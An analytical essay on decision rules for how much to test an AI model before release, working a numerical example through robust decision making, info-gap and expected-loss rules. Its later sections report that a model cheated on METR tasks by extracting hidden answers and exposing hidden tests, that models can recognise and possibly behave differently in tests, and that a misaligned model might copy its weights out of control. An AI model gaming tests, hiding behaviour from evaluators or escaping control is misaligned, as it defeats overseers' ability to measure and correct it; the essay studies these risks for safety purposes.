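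Under the European Code, the more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against people trying to break them. It must also appoint qualified evaluators who don't depend on it financially or answer to its managers, and give them enough access and time. An evaluation period of 20 business days is usually appropriate. After release, some outside evaluators must be able to study the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

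A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators can proceed without them, as long as it counts the missing check as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The running example has little room for error, because a developer that relies only on its own staff for the 99.9% figure would do better to test the model if the true figure were below about 99.3%.

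## Robust decision making: testing plans that hold up across many assumptions

The developer who relied on safeguards needed the 99.9% figure to be right, and the developer who relied on testing needed to know q. Robust decision making is a method for judging a plan when several such figures are uncertain. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed it around 2000. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among its uses.

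### Starting from the plan

Analysts usually make their best predictions and then look for the plan that suits them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, warn that when predictions are poor this leads either to gridlock, because people argue about the forecasts, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. They run the analysis backwards:

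1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, their options and the quantities they are unsure about.
2. Analysts take a proposed plan and run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions, called a future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
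4. The decision-makers revise the plan to deal with those conditions, test the new version in the same way, and weigh what it costs against the failures it prevents.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, adopted a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later simulated the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Only three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only when they changed together: rainfall declined, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

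The agency didn't have to decide how likely that combination was. When RAND added a rule to check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide, the number of failures fell to about 30. More recycling and water storage reduced failures to 25. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out, and the agency accepted 25.

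The method can also reveal that a dispute depends on an assumption nobody has examined. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Both government bodies had set that share at zero, but at almost any other value renewal would save taxpayers money.

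### A map of the running example

Suppose the developer proposes to run 167 attempts and release the model if they are clean, which was the best plan when L was 1,000 and q was 5%. The programme still fails 10% of safe models. Once the developer has paid for the attempts, releasing a model that passes is better than holding it if p is below

0.9 / (0.9 + L(1 − q)^167).

The table gives this limit for 16 combinations of L and q.

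| Detection rate q | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 82% | 32% | 4.5% | 0.47% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.026% | 0.0026% |
| 1% | 0.48% | 0.048% | 0.0048% | 0.00048% |

With the original figures, release is the better choice for any p up to about 82%, so people who disagree widely about p can still agree on the plan. If the loss L is really a million rather than 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.47%. If L is 1,000 but the detection rate q is really 1%, the limit falls to about 0.48%. A fivefold error in the detection rate therefore lowers the limit about as much as a thousandfold error in the loss.

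This happens because an error in L changes the expected loss by the same factor however many attempts are made, while an error in q compounds with each attempt. After 167 attempts, about one dangerous model in 5,000 would pass if q were 5%, and about one in five if q were 1%. After 100 attempts, mistaking a q of 1% for 5% would matter as much as a 62-fold error in L.

A developer with money for one investigation should spend it on q before arguing further about the size of the catastrophe.

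### Finding the failures and revising the plan

To apply the whole method, suppose the developer thinks p could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and uses the four values of L and the four values of q from the table. That makes 64 futures, far fewer than in a real study but enough to show the steps. The plan fails in a future if its expected value, including the cost of the attempts, is negative.

The plan fails in 26 of the 64 cases: 0 when q is 10%, 3 when q is 5%, 10 when q is 2% and 13 when q is 1%.

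In a large study, analysts use software to find such patterns, a step known as scenario discovery. The software looks for a few simple regions that contain most of the failures and few of the successes (Helgeson, 2018, *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*). In a study of California's water supply with 16 uncertain quantities, the two regions the researchers chose were defined by only three of them. Those regions contained 75% of the failures, but nearly 40% of the runs inside them were successes.

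In the testing example, the description "q is 2% or less" covers 23 of the 26 failures, and 72% of the futures it describes are failures. Adding "and L is at least 10,000" raises that share to 83% but reduces the number of failures covered to 20. The developer has to choose between missing more failures and including more false warnings.

The failures come mostly from a low detection rate, so one revision is to run five times as many attempts. Another is to keep the 167 attempts and release the model with the safeguards from the last section, which cost 0.05 and remove 99.9% of the loss. The table assumes that the developer pays for the safeguards even if it doesn't release the model. The last column shows the results for the same 64 futures if 1% of dangerous models always pass the tests.

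| Plan | Value with the original figures | Failures if every danger is detectable | Failures if 1% of dangerous models always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 attempts, release if clean | 0.87 | 26 | 43 |
| 835 attempts, release if clean | 0.81 | 3 | 40 |
| 167 attempts, release with safeguards if clean | 0.82 | 4 | 6 |

If every danger is detectable, the extra attempts remove almost all the failures. With the undetectable share included, they remove only three of 43 failures, and the safeguards do far better. But if the safeguards removed only 95% of the loss, the last plan would fail in 17 futures with every danger detectable and in 22 with the undetectable share. The next round should therefore also treat the effectiveness of the safeguards as uncertain.

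### Not a worst-case rule

A developer who followed maximin would look only at the worst of the 64 futures, in which p is 10%, L is a million and q is 1%. All three plans have a negative value there, about −18,700 for the first, −22 for the second and −18 for the third, so the developer would hold the model without testing. Minimax regret also usually depends on only a few futures.

In robust decision making, the developer sees that the second plan succeeds in 61 futures and the third in 60, and sees what the remaining failures have in common. The developer can still decide that those failures are unacceptable.

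Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also favours plans that are good enough despite large errors, but it starts from a best estimate. The analyst sets the largest acceptable loss and measures how far the true value can be from the estimate before a plan exceeds that loss. The best plan is the one that tolerates the largest error. With p at 1%, L at 1,000 and a best estimate of 5% for q, the first plan is better than holding as long as q is above about 1.4%, so it tolerates an error of about 3.6 percentage points. The plan with 835 attempts tolerates 4.7 points. To allow for errors in L as well, the analyst must decide how large an error in L counts as equal to an error of one point in q.

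Ben-Haim and a co-author argued in 2008 that info-gap's robustness model differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff, because a user of maximin has to know in advance how large the error could be. Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, replies that maximin does not require this. Sniedovich's proof lets the decision-maker choose both a plan and a distance from the estimate. The payoff is that distance if the loss stays acceptable everywhere within it, and minus infinity if it does not. Maximin then gives exactly the info-gap answer.

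The proof is convincing, but it only shows what kind of rule info-gap is, and many people have good reasons to use maximin. The more serious objection is that info-gap is local, meaning that it measures safety only around the estimate. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls this an incautious way to treat severe uncertainty. Suppose one plan works only when q is between 2% and 8%, while another fails only when q is between 3.5% and 4%. With an estimate of 5%, info-gap favours the first plan because it can tolerate an error of three points instead of one. If the developer has little reason to trust the 5%, the second plan is safer.

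### Whether counting futures hides a probability

Lempert and his collaborators often say that their method helps people see the trade-offs and does not pick the best plan. But they also recommend robustness and good-enough performance as criteria when uncertainty is deep. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this recommendation as a decision rule called robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of assumptions. "Satisfice" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

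The motive for robust satisficing, which Mogensen and Thorstad find appealing, is that a plan that is best according to someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. Other rules for choosing with a set of probability estimates give a few of them too much influence. Under maximality, a single estimate can keep an option available, and under gamma-maximin only the most pessimistic estimate matters. Robust satisficing takes account of how many estimates make each option acceptable.

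The difficulty is that the number of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analyst includes. Of the four futures in which p is 1% and L is 1,000, the first plan fails in one, where q is 1%. If the developer had spread the values of q evenly between 0 and 100%, the plan would have failed in fewer than 2% of the futures. Choosing evenly spread values amounts to treating a low q as unlikely, which is the kind of judgement people use robust decision making to avoid.

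Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged something similar in an early paper on robustness, published in 1972. Counting acceptable outcomes gives the same answer as maximising expected utility when every outcome is equally likely, an acceptable one is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. On this view, robust satisficing relies on a rough prior like any other, and differs from ordinary expected utility in ignoring how good or bad each outcome is beyond whether it is acceptable.

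That difference can change the decision. The table gives each plan's average value over the 64 futures, weighted equally and assuming every danger is detectable.

| Plan | Futures in which it succeeds | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 167 attempts, release if clean | 38 | −426 |
| 835 attempts, release if clean | 61 | 0.35 |
| 167 attempts, release with safeguards if clean | 60 | 0.38 |

The second plan succeeds in one more future than the third, but the third has the higher average. The first plan succeeds in more than half of the futures, yet its average is −426, because its failures range from about −1 to about −18,700. Counting successes gives all these failures the same weight, which is a serious defect when the failures are catastrophes. The average has a weakness too, since the single worst future accounts for more than two-thirds of the −426 and is included only because the developer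 put 10%, a million and 1% on its lists.

If the members of the committee are rival guesses at one correct probability, weighting them amounts to putting a probability on each guess, and averaging then gives a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to this objection. Some philosophers think that even an ideal reasoner with poor evidence should have an imprecise belief, in which case no member of the committee is the correct one and the weights measure only how much of the committee approves. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because Lempert and his collaborators often write as if there is a true but unknown likelihood, and they think it fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will turn out to be true.

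The 64 futures mix the two cases. p may be only a state of belief, but a particular test has some actual rate q of detecting a particular danger, so the complaint about a hidden prior is hard to escape for q.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that there is little evidence that robust decision making works in practice when a policy's effects take decades to appear, which weakens any defense of the method based on its practical success rather than its theory. The studies they mention are about how people use the tools and what they think of them.

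### What counts as good enough

Holding the model never fails in the 64 futures, because its value is always 0 and a plan fails only if its value is below 0. A developer who counted successes would therefore always hold the model. Suppose instead the goal is an expected value of at least 0.25, a quarter of the benefit of releasing a safe model. Each of the three plans succeeds in as many futures as before, but holding now fails in all 64, so this small change in the goal moves it from first place to last.

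Analysts who use robust decision making often define "good enough" by regret, so a plan succeeds if it comes close to the best available one. This suits decision-makers who don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold. Their argument treats the members of the committee as voters. If each votes only for its favourite option, similar options split the vote. Suppose 60% of the members favour testing and 40% favour holding, so testing wins. If the developer then offers two testing programmes of slightly different lengths and the 60% divide equally between them, each programme gets 30% and holding wins.

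This problem disappears if members approve every option above a fixed threshold, because adding an option can't change whether another one passes. A threshold based on regret brings the problem back, because adding an option can change the regret of the others, as adding the government laboratory did under minimax regret.

Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that if the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but everyone would still call it a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to judge releases by a fixed limit on expected loss. Even so, they conclude only that approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, and that some other method might be better than both.

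Helgeson thinks that when uncertainty is deep, much of the difficulty lies in setting up the decision, about which decision theorists have offered little advice. Someone has to choose the options, the goal and a way to divide up the possible futures before applying a decision rule. In one study of Boston's water supply, the researchers set a goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability. This divided possible future climates into those wet enough for the existing reservoirs to meet the goal and those too dry. A different goal or starting plan would have divided the climates differently, because the groups show when a given plan fails to meet a given goal.

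This approach has an advantage for testing, since the developer would have to estimate only whether q is above or below about 2%, instead of giving a whole distribution for it. The drawback is that the condition "q is 2% or less" treats a test that nearly works the same as one that never detects anything. The condition also describes only the first plan's weakness. The developer would get a different map by starting from the plan with safeguards, whose failures depend heavily on how much of the loss the safeguards remove. Helgeson's answer to the charge of bias is to repeat the exercise from several starting plans.

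The list of options can grow, although decision theorists usually take it as given. Helgeson describes adaptive policymaking, in which planners add warning signs and prepared responses to a basic plan. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, for example, a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions could trigger higher landing fees for polluting planes.

### Proposals for AI

Mengesha recommends using this approach in AI companies' safety policies. He objects that the capability thresholds in those policies concern only the company's own decisions and treat each hazard separately. None of them covers a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further, or a cyberattack that also disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. He wants governments and companies to test their policies against many such scenarios.

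Mengesha's argument is about institutions. He runs no model and does not say how much testing a developer should do. Gan's study of an AI company's computing power uses a model, but its result is a budget for safety research, not a testing level.

Mengesha's public registry of emergency plans is the part of his proposal closest to adaptive policymaking. An independent panel would choose the emergencies, and each filing would state the trigger for action, the response and the resources set aside for it. In the running example, a developer could file a commitment to restore its safeguards if outside testers showed that q was below 1.4%. Below that point, the first plan is no longer better than holding when p is 1% and L is 1,000.

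Mengesha accepts that organisations might file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. He suggests that they post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing.

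## What AI testing shows about the numbers these rules need

A developer that promises to restore its safeguards if q is below 1.4% needs someone who can measure q to within about a percentage point. The rules described so far use different figures, but all of them require a rough idea of how large the loss is and how often a test finds a real danger to determine how much testing is enough. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers gathered evidence on both. Running a test may also be dangerous, which the calculations so far have left out.

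### Estimating the probability and the loss

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating how much harm would follow. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, want to estimate that harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which analysts divide a danger such as cybercrime into scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker and target. The expected yearly loss in a scenario depends on the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does.

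Analysts first estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI. Experts then judge how each would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values, which gives a range of totals. The stopping rule can use the average of these totals as pL, so the developer doesn't have to estimate p and L separately.

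*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. The researchers invited 43 security specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each quantity and each level of benchmark difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts and produce estimates for the other scenarios.

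The specialists disagreed most about the number of attackers and the amount of damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark task became harder. Some also seem to have misjudged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the other answers and width of range was only 0.08 for one specialist, compared with 0.8 for the most consistent.

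The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities that each step of an attack would succeed, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the total loss from ransomware. In some comparisons, the humans expected an increase from AI more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The humans' average was higher than at least three-quarters of the values the computer drew, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of it. The tails of the humans' estimates became heavier as the AI in the scenario became more capable.

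How people describe the tail can even reverse a result. In two scenarios, the calculation implied that attackers with today's AI would do less damage than attackers without it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow down skilled attackers, but they had also given narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI than the wide, lopsided ones for attackers without it. Narrowing a lopsided range this way lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. A loss that is usually 1 but has a 5% chance of being 100 has an average of about 6, and leaving out the 5% chance lowers it to 1.

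Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They have little data to check them against, because attackers publish almost nothing about failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones. But if q were known to be 5%, a tenfold disagreement about pL would add only 45 attempts in the running example, so estimates this rough would be good enough for choosing the number of attempts. They are a much weaker guide to a catastrophe, because they concern crimes that happen every year, and a catastrophe has no such baseline.

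*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), takes its method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could cause an accident and estimate the likelihood of each. Engineers can often use the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each danger in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

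Rough ranges for p and L can be enough to decide how much to test but not whether to release. If an assessor puts p between 0.1% and 1% and L between 1,000 and 10,000, the expected loss pL is between 1 and 100. With q at 5%, the best number of attempts is then between 122 and 211, so the developer could run 211 and waste little. But if 1% of dangerous models always pass, the loss that testing can't remove is between 0.01 and 1. Release is clearly worthwhile at the bottom of that range and wrong at the top.

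These methods all need a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI lacks even that, because nobody has imagined many of the possible harms from advanced AI and analysts tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how often a new medicine damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how much harm it does.

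Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to lengthen the list. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar under a federal terrorism insurance programme, which has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. In a mathematical model of the process, Carpenter and colleagues find that repeating it gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, and that keeping the writers independent of the underwriters helps. They also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism, because writing out a story in detail may show that it is implausible.

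The process can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophes nobody has listed. Suppose the developer's listed scenarios add up to a 0.05% chance that the model is dangerous. With no way to test the model, the developer would release it at L = 1,000, which would be the wrong choice if the unlisted scenarios added another 0.1%.

Someone who disagrees with an estimate from these methods can point to the step they would change, which they couldn't do with the 1% our developer assumed. The ranges are as wide as before, and they get wider with more capable AI.

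### What a clean result leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, but how much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse, testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They can gain an advantage by testing a version that has had no safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, as long as nobody steals the model and does the same.

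A model acting on aims of its own might use abilities that no tester has found. Further training can't reveal these abilities when people have no examples to train on, as with a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that we lack even a theoretical way to measure how an autonomous system would use its abilities. A developer could therefore estimate q for misuse, at least in principle, by hiring people to imitate attackers, but has no comparable way to estimate it for a misaligned model.

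Tests can also lag behind a model's abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that testers report the highest level at which they catch the model. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, and the model has gone a distance d past a threshold, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

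e^(−kd).

A model that has only just crossed the threshold will almost certainly pass the test. On average, testers report a level about 1/k below the true one, where k is the test's sensitivity. If k is 1, the model must be 2.4 units past the threshold before the miss rate falls to 8.9%, the most the developer could tolerate in the original example. Doubling k would halve that distance.

Bova and colleagues recommend spending some of the testing budget on dangers close to the current estimate, to keep that estimate up to date, and some on much more severe dangers, to limit how far behind the estimate can fall. They warn that competition between AI companies may leave too little money for good tests or prevent anyone from acting on the results.

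Their model needs a value for k, which they admit is usually difficult to estimate accurately. It also assumes that milder dangers are easier for an AI to reach than severe ones, so testers can work up from the milder to the more severe. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that abilities appear in such a predictable order. If a severe ability appeared at the same time as its supposed precursor, testers would get no early warning, and the formula would make them too confident.

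### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

The non-profit METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its main measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

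| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, though all come from the same runs of the same model. METR usually scores cheating as failure, but someone who wants to misuse a model may not care whether it cheats.

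METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. METR relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

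METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

That possibility would undermine the stopping rule, which assumes that every clean attempt makes danger less likely. Suppose half of safe models show minor misbehaviour during testing, but only a tenth of dangerous ones do, because the rest have learned to hide it. A clean result would then raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 1.8%.

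### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model can hide its behaviour from testers only if it can recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript to see whether it thought the transcript came from a test. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

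The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), the newest model scored highest. The scores depend partly on the method. Some models scored as much as 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model. Models also tended to rate transcripts from Claude as more like ordinary use, so the choice of ordinary transcripts could change the ranking.

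Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted. OpenAI researchers studied unprompted recognition by reading the written reasoning of the o3 model during part of its training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of its training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero, though o3 reasoned more about how its work would be graded.

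This is better news for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests of behaviour. But models may not write down all of their reasoning. In one scenario, written reasoning about grading and oversight became far less common by the time OpenAI released the model, and the researchers could not yet tell whether the model was reasoning about them less or only writing less of that reasoning down.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes what models do, and calls it mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voicing this awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. The LessWrong post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a finding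 that models voice awareness in about 3% to 6% of runs and refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point.

A model's awareness of being tested could matter more when the model doesn't put it into words. The 2026 review describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

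The best decision for the developer in the running example depends on whether recognition varies from attempt to attempt. If a dangerous model recognises the test on a random 20.6% of attempts and behaves well on those, the detection rate falls from 5% to about 4%, and at L = 1,000 the best number of attempts rises from 167 to 205. If instead 20.6% of dangerous models recognise the test every time, the undetectable share is 20.6%. More attempts cannot remove the resulting expected loss of about 2, so the developer should hold the model.

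OpenAI's figure comes from many samples of one model, which looks more like the first case. But a model may recognise some scenarios every time and others never. If so, repeating the scenarios, however many times, would not reveal a danger that appears only in those the model always recognises.

Nobody has a set of real models known to be dangerous, so nobody can count how many of them a test would catch, and none of these studies gives a value for q or for the undetectable share. They do show that newer models are better at recognising tests, and that a result on one of the field's standard measures now depends on how testers treat cheating. Testers know much more than they did in 2024 about how their tests go wrong, and they have less reason to be confident when a test finds no danger.

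### What nine successes can show

Ordinary experiments can address some questions about danger, such as whether AI helps people without laboratory training do work that could lead to a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone.

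Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

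Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore have missed a doubling 64% of the time, far more often than the tolerable 8.9%. If the developer were worried about a doubling, a result with no significant difference would lower the probability of that danger from 1% to only about 0.7%. The developer would hold the model with or without the trial, because both probabilities are far above the break-even point of 0.1%.

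By the standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many. A developer who read "no significant difference" as "no danger" would make the mistake that Manski and Tetenov criticised in medicine.

To get more from their data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added after the trial. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main outcome's interval has the same upper limit, but it was calculated separately. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. These results make a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for the people and AI models in the trial, but they are compatible with a moderate increase in success, no effect or a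 slight reduction in success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

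If the added danger from release is proportional to the improvement AI brings, an improvement of 2.62 times is almost four times as dangerous as one of 1.42. With q at 5%, this difference would add only about 26 attempts. But at the bottom of the interval, AI adds no danger, and the developer would have no reason to test for it. The interval therefore matters more for deciding whether biological misuse needs safeguards than for deciding how long to test.

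This input has improved the most, because a measurement has replaced a guess. The measurement comes from a trial whose design and main outcome the researchers registered before they began. It is out of date because the models tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since later models make fewer errors in sequence analysis and people are getting better at using them. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which an actual attacker would have to do alone.

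### When the test does the damage

So far, each attempt has taken only computing power and staff time. But each one also involves running the model, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that using a powerful misaligned model even inside the company could lead to a loss of control. For example, the model might get past the company's security and copy its weights to a server that nobody monitors.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules of METR's tests, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get around restrictions. METR describes no damage from either, but such behaviour is a reason to include the possibility of harm in the calculation.

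Let h be the probability that a single attempt causes the catastrophic loss L, averaged over safe and dangerous models. For example, one attempt in 100,000 might end with the model outside the developer's control, and one such escape in 10,000 might grow into a catastrophe, which would make h one in a billion. Each attempt then has an expected cost of c + hL instead of c, and another attempt is worth running as long as

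pL(1 − q)^n × q > c + hL.

At L = 1,000, a hazard of one in a billion adds 0.000001 to the 0.0001 cost of each attempt, an increase of 1%. At L = 1,000,000, it adds 0.001, ten times the original cost. The table uses a q of 5% and assumes every danger is detectable.

| Loss L | Best number of attempts, no hazard | Net value, no hazard | Best number of attempts, hazard of one in a billion | Net value, hazard of one in a billion |
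|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.87 | 166 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 211 | 0.87 | 210 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 256 | 0.86 | 243 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 301 | 0.86 | 254 | 0.59 |
| 10,000,000 | 346 | 0.85 | Hold without testing | 0 |

The best number of attempts keeps rising with L if testing carries no hazard, but never goes above about 256 if it does, because a larger catastrophe makes the test more dangerous as well as more useful. Once L exceeds about 3.1 million, the expected loss from testing is greater than the benefit of releasing a safe model, and the developer should hold the model without running the test.

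A smaller hazard is enough to matter if q is unknown, because the developer then needs many more attempts. At L = 100,000, with every value of q equally likely, the best programme has a net value of 0.259. A hazard of one in a billion doubles the cost of each attempt and lowers the net value to just below zero.

A developer who counts only its own losses will also underestimate the hazard. Estimating h is hard because it requires counting every test run as well as every escape, and judging how likely an escape is to grow into something much worse. A developer with no escapes on record could not tell whether h was closer to one in a billion or one in a trillion.

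The developer can pay to reduce the hazard h, for example by running tests on simulated networks with no connection to real ones. At L = 1,000,000, cutting h from one in a billion to one in ten billion would raise the net value of testing from 0.59 to 0.83. The developer should be willing to pay up to 0.24 for this reduction, the cost of 2,400 attempts.

However, a simulated network may give the model more clues that it is being tested, which would lower q. In this example, the safer test would still be better unless it cut the detection rate from 5% to below about 0.9%.

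## One testing decision under each rule

A developer with figures for p, L and q still needs a rule to turn them into a decision. The table applies five rules to the running example, leaving aside the hazard of running the tests. Each attempt costs 0.0001, the whole programme fails 10% of safe models, and L is 1,000 except in the second column.

Under minimax regret, the developer accepts a maximum regret of 0.1B, not counting the cost of the attempts. Under precaution, the developer presumes that the model is dangerous until clean results bring the probability below one in a million. Under robust satisficing, the developer aims for an expected value of at least 0.25 and considers the four values of p from 0.01% to 10% used earlier. For the other rules that need p, the developer uses 1%.

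| Rule | L = 1,000, q = 5% | L = 1,000,000, q = 5% | q unknown | 1% of dangerous models undetectable, q = 5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 167 attempts, release if clean | 301 attempts, release if clean | 315 attempts, release if clean | 166 attempts, release if clean |
| Maximin | Hold without testing | Hold without testing | Hold without testing | Hold without testing |
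| Minimax regret | 180 attempts, release if clean | 315 attempts, release if clean | Hold without testing | Hold without testing |
| Precaution | 182 attempts, release if clean | 182 attempts, release if clean | Hold, because the 11,200 attempts needed would cost more than B | Hold, because no number of attempts is enough |
| Robust satisficing | 102 or more attempts, release if clean | 237 or more attempts, release if clean | 526 or more attempts, release if clean | 57 or more attempts, release if clean |

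Under the precaution rule, the developer would need 180 attempts if safe models always passed. One in ten safe models fails, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence of safety and the developer needs two more.

The rules require different assumptions about the unknown q. For expected loss and precaution, the developer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For minimax regret, q could be as low as zero. For robust satisficing, q is one of the four values from 1% to 10% used earlier.

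### Why the answers agree when detection is understood

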